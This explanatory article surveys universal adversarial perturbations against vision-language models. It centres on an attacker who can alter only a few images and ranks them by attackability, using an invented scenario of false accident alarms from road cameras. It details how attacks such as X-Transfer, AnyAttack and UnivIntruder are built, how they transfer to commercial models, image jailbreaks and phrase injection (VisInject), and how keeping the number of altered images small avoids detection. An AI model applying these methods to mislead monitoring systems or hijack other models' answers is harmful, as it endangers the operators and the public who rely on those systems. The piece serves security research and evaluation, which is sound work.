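# Attacks on vision-language models when only a few inputs can be perturbed

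## An attacker who can alter only a few images

A vision-language model takes images and text together and either answers in text or scores how well an image and a text match. Assistants that accept photographs use these models, as do some systems that monitor camera feeds. Small, deliberate changes to an image's pixels can make the models answer wrongly, and one fixed pattern of changes can work on many different images. Researchers usually measure the danger by adding the pattern to every image in a test set. *Image Triaging for Budget-Aware Universal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead assumes an attacker who can add such a pattern to only a small share of the images and so has to choose which ones.

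Suppose a road authority sends 10,000 road-camera images a day to a vision-language model and asks whether each one shows an accident. On one day, all 10,000 show ordinary traffic. An attacker can alter 100 of them, or 1%, and wants to cause false alarms that send crews to roads where there has been no accident. This example is invented, but *Image Triaging* also uses a road-accident monitoring task and reports results for the same 1% share.

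### From pixels to an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) divides a vision-language model into a visual encoder that turns an image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), a language model that generates text, and a mechanism that lets the language model use the vectors. In models that answer in text, this mechanism is often simple. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) describes it as a connector, usually a single linear layer, that converts the encoder's vectors into a form the language model can use.

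The *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026) gives formulas for how an image reaches the language model. The encoder produces one vector for each of the image's N patches. A merger combines each s × s square of neighbouring patches into one vector, which leaves N/s² vectors, and a projector gives these the same length as the language model's word vectors. With s = 2, an image of 1,024 patches becomes 256 vectors. The language model processes them together with the text and predicts its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Qwen 2.5 VL, an openly available model from Alibaba, works in much the same way. According to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), its patch vectors enter the language model's context like the vector of any other token.

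In the road authority's system, the language model receives the question and the camera image as one sequence of vectors and answers with the most likely continuation, "yes" or "no". It has no other input, so if changed pixels shift the vectors far enough towards those that a picture of a crash would produce, the answer changes too.

Models that match images with text compare the vectors produced by an image encoder and a text encoder, and have no such answering stage. An attack on them succeeds when the model pairs an image with the wrong text. The two families are related, since the encoder in Qwen 2.5 VL was first trained in the style of CLIP, a well-known matching model that learned to give an image and its caption similar vectors.

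### Perturbations, victims and surrogates

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition of an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Most research uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker adds a perturbation δ, a small change to each pixel, to a clean image x. The model's answer changes, but the picture looks the same. *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2023) writes this as f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), where f is the model and the size of δ stays below a limit ε.

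Many attacks compute a new δ for every image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single δ used for all images. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues with showing that one small pattern can make an image classifier (a model that sorts images into a fixed list of classes) misclassify most images, and that the pattern carries over to classifiers of other designs. This helps a constrained attacker, who can do the heavy computation beforehand and then only has to add δ to an image during the attack.

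To compute δ, the attacker normally needs access to a model's internals, and the road authority is unlikely to share those of its own model. The attacker therefore computes δ on a surrogate model, one whose weights are freely available, and uses it against the victim model, the one under attack. The attack transfers if it also works on the victim. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) assumes the strict form of this setting, in which the attacker has ordinary image–text pairs and surrogates but no access to the victim's architecture, weights, outputs or labels. Transfer is never certain, but it also occurs with commercial models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that their method improves on an earlier attack against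 three whose internals they could not inspect: Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong answer that the attacker wants. For models that answer in text, *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) counts misleading captions and incorrect answers to questions about a picture as untargeted harm, and calls an attack targeted only when the attacker chooses the response. In the targeted attack in *VisInject* (2026), the attacker fixes a short phrase in advance, can alter only the pixels of an uploaded image, and succeeds if the phrase or a close variant appears in the reply. The wording of the question affects how much the two goals differ. If the road authority's model may answer only yes or no, any wrong answer about a quiet road is the one the attacker wants. If it describes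 the scene freely, the answer "a flooded street" meets the untargeted goal but not the targeted one.

### Two limits that share a name

The word "budget" has several meanings in this literature. It can mean the size limit, ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel. *VisInject*, for example, has a "noise budget" of 16/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. It can also mean the attack budget, which is the number k of images the attacker may alter out of the n available, or the share k/n. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) uses both senses, calling the first a "perturbation budget" and the second an "online attack budget". In *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), the attacker also alters the text and has a "substitution budget"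 for words. Papers on trial-and-error attacks refer to query budgets.

The size limit restricts how much an altered image can differ from the original, and the attack budget limits how many images can be altered. In the road example, an attacker could alter 100 images at ε = 16/255, or 1,000 images with a much fainter pattern. A larger ε generally makes each attempt more likely to succeed. In *LAMP* (2026), which attacks models that take several images in one query, the success rate rises significantly with ε. But a larger ε also makes each altered image easier to spot, so an attacker who must keep k small to avoid discovery cannot simply compensate with a stronger pattern.

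### The problem in symbols

Number the images x₁ to xₙ. Write q for the text that accompanies each one (here the question about accidents), f for the victim model and t for the answer that the attacker wants. The pattern δ is fixed and respects the size limit. Let sᵢ equal 1 if the model answers t to xᵢ + δ and q but not to the clean xᵢ and q, and let sᵢ equal 0 otherwise. The condition on the clean image keeps out false alarms that the model would have raised anyway. The attacker then picks a set S of images so as to

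maximise Σ sᵢ, summed over the images in S, subject to |S| ≤ k.

Mladenovic and colleagues stated a problem of this form for image classifiers. Their attacker computes a separate perturbation for each chosen image and adds up the model's loss, which grows as the answer gets worse. The version above counts successes instead. If δ is fixed, the attacker only has to choose S.

An attacker who knew every sᵢ could take any k images with sᵢ = 1. If m of the n images have sᵢ = 1, the best possible number of successes is the smaller of k and m, while a random choice of k images gives km/n on average. Suppose the pattern would work on 2,000 of the 10,000 road images. A random hundred then yields about 20 false alarms, and a perfect choice yields 100. If the pattern would work on 9,500, a random hundred yields about 95, so choosing carefully adds little. Selection is useful when the pattern fails on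 most images and k is small enough for the attacker to avoid them.

In practice, the attacker does not know sᵢ, because finding it requires running the victim model on the altered image. The attacker can instead estimate each image's attackability, which is how easily the clean image can be turned into a successful attack. Because the objective is a plain sum, the best policy is to rank the images by estimated chance of success and alter the top k. This procedure is called image triaging.

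The calculation assumes that each image goes to the model separately and that all successes are worth the same. These assumptions fit false alarms fairly well, but an attacker who wants to hide one particular crash has no choice of target. Levy and colleagues make the same distinction for classifiers: a malware author can pick the most promising of many programs, whereas someone tampering with a given patient's scan can only try different perturbations on that scan. An attacker limited to a single fixed pattern can't vary the perturbation either.

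Gilmer and colleagues found that nearly every defence paper they surveyed instead gives the attacker an image drawn at random from the data, allows any perturbation within ε, and reports the average error over all such draws. In the notation above, S is then the whole collection and the result is m/n, or 20% in the first road example. An attacker who chose images at random would achieve the same rate at any attack budget. The average doesn't show whether an attacker could have identified the 2,000 vulnerable images among the 10,000 beforehand, and two models with the same 20% may differ greatly in this respect.

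In the similar case of video, NIST distinguishes sparse attacks, which perturb a few frames, from dense attacks, which perturb all of them. However, a video classifier gives one label to the whole clip, so the altered frames all contribute to a single error, whereas each road image gets its own answer.

### What the attacker knows

How well an attacker can choose which images to alter depends on how many they see before deciding. An attacker who has copied the day's 10,000 images before the road authority processes them can compare them all and alter the best 100. So can someone who selects photographs from a private archive to upload. An attacker who intercepts images between the cameras and the model must alter each one or let it through as it arrives, without knowing whether later images will be easier to attack. Mladenovic and colleagues study this second situation, in which every decision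 is final.

The other unknown is the victim model. With query access, the attacker can submit inputs and read the answers. Unlimited and unobserved queries would solve the selection problem, because 10,000 trial runs with δ added would reveal every sᵢ. If the operator watches the queries, each trial is an altered image that somebody may notice, and it counts against the same budget as the attack. Building a separate perturbation for each image by trial and error takes even more queries. NIST reports that recent techniques against classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so 100 images could still take tens of thousands.

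An attacker who cannot query the victim model has only surrogate models to work with. Levy and colleagues assume an attacker who has a single attempt or gets no feedback. The method in *Image Triaging* learns from the outcomes of attacks on surrogates and needs no queries to the victim when the attacker deploys the pattern.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides some evidence on which assumption is realistic. In its survey of 271 people working with AI in industry, 48.1% said that outsiders could not query their model and 39.5% said that they could. About 15% of respondents allowed outsiders fewer than 100 queries, about 15% set no limit, and only 4.8% reported the range of 100 to 1,000, where most of the published trial-and-error attacks fell. Another 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders but showed them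 neither the outputs nor the model, so an attacker would have to rely on transfer. The survey ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and left out people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to hosted vision-language assistants, which any account holder can query. It is more informative about a model inside a road authority's control room.

### How realistic a small attack budget is

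The recurring reasons for a small k are limited access, cost, and the risk of detection. Some of these justify the selection problem better than others.

An attacker may have access to only some of the images. If the 10,000 road images come from 100 cameras, 100 from each, an attacker who has broken into one camera has an attack budget of 1%, but no choice of which images to alter, because the attacker alters all 100 from that camera and cannot touch the rest. An attacker with limited access has to select images only when they can decide how to use that access, for instance when choosing which 100 of 10,000 archived photographs to send through an account that accepts 100 uploads. Deciding which camera to break into is also a choice, though a coarser one, between batches of images whose contents the attacker may not know yet.

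The risk of detection is a stronger reason to assume this limit, because an attacker who can reach every image may still not dare to alter more than a few. Mladenovic and colleagues base their argument mainly on this risk. Each additional altered input raises the chance of detection, particularly under stateful detection, which compares an input with earlier ones, and once the defender detects the attack, later attempts fail too. Levy and colleagues give as examples face recognition at an airport and fraud detection at a bank, where one failed attempt may lock the attacker out. An attacker who reuses a fixed pattern has more reason for caution, because every altered image carries the same trace.

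The argument from limited resources is the weakest of the three here. Mladenovic and colleagues point out that attacking every item may take too much computation when n is large. This is true of an attack that optimises a new perturbation each time, but adding a finished pattern to an image takes almost no computation. In that case, the argument holds only if every altered image needs something scarce, such as a fresh account or an hour of somebody's work.

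An attacker who can alter one image can often alter them all. Malicious software on the server that collects the camera feeds can alter 10,000 images as easily as 100. If no person looks at the images and no detector compares them, the attacker has no reason to stop at 100, and the usual evaluation, which perturbs every image, describes the threat correctly. A small attack budget is the better assumption when the attacker can reach many images but the operator is watching, or when uploads are capped but the attacker can choose which images to send.

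Gilmer and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether an attacker needs a faint perturbation at all. They point out that an attacker who could subtly alter a stop sign to confuse a self-driving car could more easily knock the sign over, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. In 2018 they could not find a real product against which an attacker strictly needed an unnoticeable change, although they granted that a less noticeable one gives better deniability and may stay in use for longer. The same argument applies to the road authority, because anyone who can rewrite a camera's image could paste in a photograph of a real crash. A faint pattern is worth the trouble only if a person is likely to look at the image afterwards, see ordinary traffic and blame the alarm on an unreliable model.

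The evidence on real attackers mostly supports the sceptics. None of the real-world cases that NIST describes involves a fixed pixel pattern. In one of them, researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had been uncertain about and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimising anything. However, the detector had flagged all 4,600 samples for human review. It would not have flagged a perturbed image that it misclassified with high confidence, so the count is weak evidence of how often attackers have used such perturbations.

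## How one perturbation is made to work on many images

The attacker in the road example needs one pattern that will cause false alarms on photographs the cameras have not taken yet. According to *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced such patterns, called universal perturbations, for image classifiers in 2017 and also pointed to a reason they exist. The boundaries that deep networks draw between classes share geometric properties, so the same small change can move very different images across a boundary. Later researchers made universal perturbations for object detectors and for segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image.

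### One pattern from many images

To build such a pattern, the attacker looks for the δ that does the most damage on average:

maximise E[L(f(x + δ, q), y)] over δ, subject to |δ| ≤ ε at every pixel.

Here E is the average over the images the model may see, y is the correct answer, and L is a loss that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with the wanted answer t and minimises the loss.

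The attacker can't average over future photographs, so they use a collection of training images. At each step, they add the current δ to a batch of these images and compute the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would help on average across the batch. They then change each pixel of δ by a small fixed amount in the helpful direction and bring any value that has gone past ε back to that limit. A change that helps on one photograph and hurts on the next cancels out, so δ mostly keeps the changes that work on many photographs.

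Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, measured how the number of training images affects an attack's success. They built patterns on open models at ε = 16/255, each meant to make any photograph look to a model like a chosen target image, and asked GPT-4o to describe the altered photographs. Patterns built from two photographs succeeded on 95% of those photographs but only 9% of new ones. Patterns built from twenty succeeded on 85.5% of the photographs used to build them and 61.7% of new ones.

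### Aiming at the image encoder

The objective above is computed from the model's answer. Most universal attacks on vision-language models use only the image encoder, because an attacker is most likely to have a copy of that part, or something close to one. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) points out that LLaVA, BLIP2, MiniGPT-4 and other well-known models attach a CLIP image encoder to a language model. With only the encoder, the attacker can compute a pattern that gives an image of a quiet road the vectors of a crash, without labels, a question or the language model.

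The argument is strongest when the victim model uses the same encoder that the attacker used as a surrogate. It also applies, though less securely, to encoders that have a different design but were trained in a similar way on similar web images. Both attacks in *Image Triaging*, X-Transfer and AnyAttack, depend on transfer between such different encoders.

### X-Transfer: many surrogate encoders

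X-Transfer has an untargeted and a targeted form. The untargeted attack minimises the average similarity between g(x + δ) and g(x), where g is a surrogate's image encoder, x is a clean image and x + δ is its altered version. The targeted attack maximises the average similarity between g(x + δ) and h(t), where h is the surrogate's text encoder and t is a text description such as "a car crash". *Image Triaging* deals with targeted patterns.

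A pattern built on one encoder tends to fit the quirks of that encoder, so Huang and colleagues use up to 64. Computing gradients through all of them at every step would be slow, and their method therefore picks a few at a time: 4 out of 16, 8 out of 32 or 16 out of 64. It treats the choice as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to decide which slot machines to play without knowing how well each one pays. Encoder j gets the score

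Rⱼ + √(2 ln C / Cⱼ),

where Rⱼ is a running average that is high when the current pattern has not yet fooled the encoder, Cⱼ is the number of times the method has picked it, and C is the total number of picks. The first term favours encoders that still resist, and the second favours encoders that the method has rarely tried. The highest scorers take part in the next step. The training images come from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the method goes through them once with ε = 12/255, moving each pixel by 0.5/255 per step.

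For untargeted attacks, Huang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the relative drop in a model's score on its task, so a fall in accuracy from 80% to 20% counts as 75%. A pattern from a single surrogate had an average success rate of 48.4% against nine victim encoders across eight image-classification datasets. The average was 69.2% with 16 surrogates to choose from, 73.6% with 32 and 75.6% with 64. None of the nine victims was among the surrogates.

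Most of this gain comes from having many encoders rather than from how they are chosen. When Huang and colleagues picked 4 of the 16 encoders at random at each step, the drop was still 66.9%, compared with 69.2% when their scoring rule chose them. Going from one encoder to random picks from sixteen therefore added about 18 points, and the scoring rule added about 2, though Huang and colleagues call the random result significantly poorer and credit the scoring rule with the method's success. The type of encoder also matters. Patterns from convolutional networks, an older design, did poorly against vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches), while patterns from transformers also worked on convolutional networks.

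The choice of training images made less difference. Replacing ImageNet with MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday scenes, lowered the average only from 69.2% to 65.4%. So the road attacker could probably build a working pattern without any footage from the road authority's cameras.

Some of the patterns hint at how one δ can act on so many images. To a person, the untargeted ones look like buildings mixed with scraps of nonsense text. CLIP evidently encodes them as something else, and they can outweigh the image underneath. With one pattern added, OpenAI's largest CLIP encoder in the test labelled 99.2% of the images in CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) as rays, the fish. On ImageNet, which has larger pictures and far more classes, the most common label was "jay", with only 18%, so the underlying image still affected the result.

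Huang and colleagues tested targeted patterns with ten descriptions, adding each in turn to the list of possible labels. An attack succeeded if the altered image matched the attacker's description better than any real label. With 64 surrogate models, the attack success rate averaged 80.4%, ranging from 54.5% on a dataset of car models to 100% on CIFAR-10.

The evidence is weaker for models that answer in text. The untargeted patterns reduced caption quality on MSCOCO by 64.1% for BLIP2, 53.3% for OpenFlamingo, 29.6% for LLaVA and 28.6% for MiniGPT-4. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same image encoder, so the large gap between them must come from the parts of the models after the encoder. For targeted patterns, Huang and colleagues compared each caption with the attacker's description using BLEU-4, a measure of shared word sequences that runs from 0 to 100. Average scores on MSCOCO with 64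 surrogates were between 11.3 and 17.8. They conclude that the captions closely match the target. Harmless rewording also lowers BLEU-4, but scores this low can't show how often the model gave the attacker's answer.

### AnyAttack: from a target picture to a pattern

X-Transfer runs a new optimisation for each target. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) instead trains a decoder, a neural network that takes a description of any target picture and produces a pattern for it in one pass. In the road example, the attacker would supply a photograph of a crash and add the resulting pattern to pictures of ordinary traffic.

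Training needs no labels, because each training image serves as its own target. A CLIP encoder, which stays fixed, turns image i into a vector zᵢ of 512 numbers. From zᵢ alone, the decoder produces a pattern that changes no pixel by more than 16/255. The method adds the pattern to a different image from the same batch, passes the result through the encoder and obtains a second vector, z′ᵢ. The loss for image i is

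−log [ exp(zᵢ · z′ᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · z′ⱼ / τ) ].

The loss is small when the altered image resembles its own target i and the images altered for other targets do not. The temperature τ controls how heavily the loss penalizes images altered for other targets that still come close to i, and Zhang and colleagues lower it from 1 to 0.07 over the first 10,000 steps. They also pair the patterns with the batch's images in five different shuffled orders, so that the decoder learns patterns that work regardless of the image they are added to. They train the decoder for 520,000 steps on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned images from the web, and then fine-tune it on smaller datasets. The stronger version uses two further encoders as surrogates during fine-tuning.

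AnyAttack's decoder never receives the image that will carry the perturbation, so it always produces the same δ for a fixed target. This makes AnyAttack universal across carrier images. Lu and colleagues list it among the methods that tailor a perturbation to each image, but their own measurements fit a universal attack. AnyAttack performed about the same on images they had used for optimisation and on new ones (6.2% and 6.1% on GPT-4o).

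Zhang and colleagues tested it on CLIP, BLIP, BLIP2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. In a test with 1,000 target images from MSCOCO, they used a larger CLIP model to rank captions by how well they matched the altered image. A caption of the attacker's target ranked first in 12.0% of cases and in the top ten in 47.4%. Without the two extra encoders, these rates were 4.8% and 23.6%. The extra encoders also raised success from 17.5% to 44.8% in a test of whether a model accepts a sentence as a match for an image. As with X-Transfer, much of the attack's strength comes from using several surrogates.

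They also tested two commercial models with 100 target images. Each model received an altered image with a text about the target and rated the text as highly relevant, partially relevant or not relevant. Gemini 1.5 Flash rated the text highly or partially relevant in 31% of cases, and GPT-4o mini did so in 38%. Because partial matches count as successes, these figures are better read as upper estimates of how often the models mistook the altered image for the target.

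An attacker may not need to train or optimise anything. Huang and colleagues have published finished patterns for targeted and untargeted attacks. In the public demonstration of *VisInject*, a visitor can choose a prepared attack, upload a photograph and download an altered version.

### Other constructions

C-PGC, by Fang and colleagues, also trains a generator network, but it reverses CLIP's training method so that the generator learns to push an image and its caption apart. When Huang and colleagues tested it for comparison, the best C-PGC pattern reduced the nine victim encoders' accuracy by 51.6%, and the version built on a convolutional surrogate reduced it by about 24%. Huang and colleagues' own plain objective with one surrogate achieved a 48.4% reduction, so C-PGC's more elaborate training gains little by itself. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language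 Models* makes the change to the text universal too, using the same replacement word every time.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents UnivIntruder, a method that needs only one CLIP model. The attacker names a target class and the other classes in words. The method trains δ so that the change from the clean image's vector to the altered image's vector points in the same direction as the change from the text vector of the image's true class to that of the target class. In the road example, δ would move the image's vector in the direction that leads from "quiet road" to "crash". Comparing these changes, rather than the vectors themselves, is meant to remove whatever is peculiar to the training images. To keep δ from fitting one encoder too closely, the method also rescales, rotates and shifts the altered images at random. Xu and colleagues report success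 rates of up to 85% on ImageNet classifiers and up to 80% on vision-language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5.

All of these methods work on the encoder's output. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes the weak transfer of earlier attacks to this, arguing that a perturbation that relies only on the surrogate's final layer overfits to that surrogate. A universal perturbation can instead target parts inside the encoder, such as the value components of its middle layers (the information that its attention mechanism passes on). The rationale is that an encoder's weak points are concentrated in a few places.

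### Results on closed commercial models

The most useful comparison comes from Lu and colleagues, who ran several attacks under the same conditions against models whose internals they could not see. They used 100 target images, built each pattern from 20 photographs and tested it on 30 others. The victim model described both the altered photograph and the target, and an attack counted as a success if a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3. Two methods are helpful as reference points. FOA-Attack, a strong method, optimises a perturbation for each image separately. Its plain universal version uses the same optimisation but fits one pattern to all 20 photographs.

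| Attack | GPT-4o, training photographs | GPT-4o, new photographs | Gemini 2.0, new photographs | Claude, new photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOA-Attack | 93.0% | 3.3% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| AnyAttack | 6.2% | 6.1% | 6.4% | 5.3% |
| UnivIntruder | 15.0% | 17.9% | 21.1% | 10.9% |
| Plain universal version | 66.7% | 38.0% | 36.8% | 8.7% |
| Lu and colleagues | 85.5% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 15.9% |

FOA-Attack's drop from 93.0% to 3.3% shows that a perturbation made for one image rarely works on another. Fitting a single pattern to all 20 photographs gives the largest improvement. Lu and colleagues then add three refinements. The first compares the perturbed image with several crops of the target image at each step, including one centred on the part that the surrogate attends to most, and raises the rate on GPT-4o from 38.0% to 51.0%. The second gives more weight to image regions that already resemble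 the target, which slightly lowers the rate on Claude but adds one point on GPT-4o. The third starts from a pattern already trained on many other targets and raises the rate to the final 61.7%.

AnyAttack and UnivIntruder do much worse here than in their own papers. For AnyAttack, the measure explains at least part of the difference, since partial relevance no longer counts as success. For UnivIntruder, Xu and colleagues reported their best rates, for targets named in words, whereas Lu and colleagues averaged over 100 pictures of everyday scenes. Lu and colleagues' measure is still not strict. On GPT-4o, it counted 61.7% of the descriptions as successes, but only 52.0% contained at least one of three keywords for the target, and 9.9% contained all three.

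The newest closed models tested are GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The figures in the table come from older models, whose rates differ by a factor of almost four. Choosing images carefully helps most where the rate is low, as it is on Claude.

### The evidence against transfer

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, made the most thorough attempt to find transfer and mostly failed. Using more than 40 open models, they optimised images to jailbreak a model, which means getting it to give harmful help it would normally refuse. Every image worked on the model it was optimised for, but almost none worked on any other, even when the two models shared an image encoder. An image optimised against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no model outside the group.

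They found that an attack on one model transferred only partially, and only to near-copies of that model. When two models started from identical components and one had seen more training data, the attack raised the victim's score for harmful help from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the model attacked directly. An image made for a model after one round of training had little effect on the same model after three. Attacks made against eight close relatives of the victim together transferred strongly, except to a victim trained in two stages instead of one.

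In that study, "universal" means that one image has to work with many requests, whereas in the road example one perturbation has to work on many images, with the same question each time. The study therefore does not test whether a pattern carries over from one photograph to another. Its tests of whether an attack carries over from one vision-language model to another contradict the idea that a shared encoder is enough for this to happen.

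Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that an attack on the data that all models receive can transfer, but an attack on a model's internal representation cannot unless the other model's representation has a similar geometry. Their simplest case is a pair of networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation and w is a fixed vector that turns it into an output. The second rotates the same representation and has its own w, which cancels the rotation. Any change to x therefore has the same effect on both outputs. If an attacker instead adds a vector d directly to the representation, the first output changes by w · d and the second by w · (Qd), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation, this second change is as likely to help the network as to harm it, and its typical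 size shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. With 4,096 dimensions, its size averages just over 1% of the effect on the first network.

Gupta and colleagues argue that, to a language model with an encoder attached, an image behaves more like a change to the internal representation than like data that all models share. Each vision-language model learns its own projector between the encoder and the language model, and they found that no two models they compared had similar vectors after this step. When they optimised a jailbreak directly on those vectors, bypassing the encoder and projector, it did transfer. An attacker who can alter only pixels cannot do this, so the experiment supports their explanation but does not offer a new attack. They acknowledge that the theory is limited, because real networks differ by more than a rotation and the similarity measures they used are rough.

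The failures and the successes may be compatible, because the attacks have different aims. X-Transfer and AnyAttack are designed to change how the encoder represents a picture. Every projector is trained to convert that representation into its own format, so if the encoder represents a quiet road as a crash, most language models should receive it as a crash. Consistent with this, Gupta and colleagues found that the vectors for the same picture differed after the projectors but, in models with the same language model, were highly similar again by its last layer. A jailbreak has to make the language model do something it was trained not to do, and this may depend on exact vectors that only one projector produces. None of the papers tests this explanation directly. If it is right, the road attacker has the easier kind of task, because the aim is to make the model misreport what a picture shows.

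Ye, Li and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models*, also say that existing universal methods often transfer poorly between models, particularly when the attacker has no access to the victim model. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, agree with Schaeffer and colleagues that earlier image jailbreaks overfit to a single surrogate, and propose a method to correct this. Both papers introduce new attacks and so have a reason to stress the failings of earlier ones, but the low rates that Lu and colleagues measured for AnyAttack and UnivIntruder also suggest that universal attacks transfer poorly.

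*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* reported in 2026 that nobody had tested universal attacks on driving systems built around vision-language models. An attacker who fixes a patch to a roadside structure cannot know which model a passing car uses, so the attack depends entirely on transferring from other models.

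## How success is counted when only some images are attacked

Most of the success rates above come from tests in which researchers altered every image. When an attacker alters only some of the images, the same number of successes can give a high or low rate, depending on the denominator. In the earlier hypothetical example, the pattern works on 2,000 of the 10,000 road images, so altering 100 at random causes about 20 false alarms. An attacker who ranks the images first might get 85 false alarms from the top 100, while one who alters all 10,000 gets 2,000.

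### The measures and their arithmetic

Success at budget is the attack success rate among the k images the attacker chose to alter, which is 85% for the ranked attack and 20% for the random one. The total number of successes is 85 and 20, respectively. Dividing that total by n gives the share of all images attacked successfully, which is 0.85% for the ranked attack, compared with 20% when every image is attacked.

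The gain over random choice is the success at budget divided by m/n, where m is the number of images on which the pattern works. In the example, it is 85% divided by 20%, or 4.25. The ceiling is the success at budget of a perfect ranking. Here it is 100% up to an attack budget of 20% (k = 2,000), after which there are no vulnerable images left to add. It falls to 50% at k = 4,000 and to 20% at k = 10,000, where every image is attacked.

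Four invented attacks on collections of 10,000 images show how these measures can disagree.

| Attack | Pattern works on | Images altered | Successes | Success at budget | Share of all images | Gain over random | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 100 | 85 | 85% | 0.85% | 4.25× | 85% |
| B | 6,000 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 0.90% | 1.5× | 90% |
| C | 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 5% | 2.5× | 50% |
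| D | 50 | 100 | 45 | 45% | 0.45% | 90× | 90% |

B has a higher success at budget than A, but its pattern works on most images anyway, so its ranking adds much less. C causes nearly six times as many false alarms as A, but half of its altered images achieve nothing, and each of them could give the attacker away. D has the lowest success at budget but an excellent ranking. Only 50 images were vulnerable, and the ranking found 45 of them. The four attacks are in the same order by share of all images as by total only because the collections are equally large. An attack with 60 successes among 1,000 images would have a higher share (6%) than any of them, but fewer successes than A.

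An attacker who fears discovery cares most about success at budget, while the road authority cares about the total because it has to send out a crew each time. The gain over random choice measures what the ranking contributes, but it cannot exceed a factor of n/m, which is 5 for A and about 1.7 for B.

*Image Triaging for Budget-Aware Universal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* reports success at budget of "up to 73–97%" for an attack budget of 1%, across six models and two attacks. "Up to" means these are the best results, not averages. How much of the success is due to the ranking depends on how often the pattern works on a random image. A result of 73% would be nearly five times the random rate if that rate were 15%, but 97% would be only about 1.4 times a random rate of 70%. *Image Triaging* also finds that the gains are largest at small budgets. The gains must eventually shrink as the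 budget grows, because every ranking ends at the same success rate, m/n, once the attacker alters every image.

### How certain a rate from 100 images is

A small attack budget also means a small sample. The usual textbook confidence interval is unreliable here, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Wilson interval as a better choice for small samples. If p is the measured rate, the interval runs between the two values of

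[p + z²/2k ± z√(p(1 − p)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k),

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 85 successes out of 100, this gives about 77% to 91%. For attack B's 90 out of 100, it gives about 83% to 94%, so these results are not enough to establish that B has the higher success at budget. If all 100 attempts succeeded, the textbook formula would return an interval of zero width, while Wilson's would still allow a true rate as low as 96%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several methods on synthetic and real test results and also recommends Wilson's for yes/no outcomes.

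The formula assumes that the trials are independent. The 100 top-ranked images could easily come from the same few cameras at the same time of day, and 100 near-copies amount to far fewer than 100 independent tests. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which tests language models on games, had the same problem with repeated trials that shared a prompt. When it resampled whole groups of related trials instead of single trials, the intervals for individual models widened by a median factor of 4.1. The equivalent for the road images would be to resample whole cameras instead of single images.

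### A changed answer or the attacker's answer

All of these measures depend on what counts as one success. An attack can be counted as successful whenever it changes the model's answer, or only when it produces the answer the attacker wanted. The two definitions are equivalent for the road authority's yes/no question, but they can give very different success rates when answers are free-form.

*VisInject* first optimises an image that makes a model reply with a chosen phrase whatever the question is, then uses AnyAttack's decoder to turn this image into a faint pattern. The researchers made 21 patterns, one for each combination of seven phrases and three groups of surrogate models. They added each pattern to the same seven pictures, some natural photographs and the rest screenshots or scanned documents. They then asked every model in that pattern's surrogate group 15 harmless questions about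 each picture and compared its answers with those it gave about the clean version. This gave 6,615 pairs of answers from four small open models. Every model tested was also a surrogate, so the attack did not have to transfer to an unknown model.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored each pair for disruption and injection. Disruption was how far the answer had moved from the clean answer: not at all, slightly, substantially or completely. Injection was how much of the attacker's phrase appeared in the answer: nothing, a weak trace of its theme, a partial match (such as "account number" for "card number") or the phrase itself. A simple program measured disruption a second way, by counting every pair whose texts were less than 85% similar.

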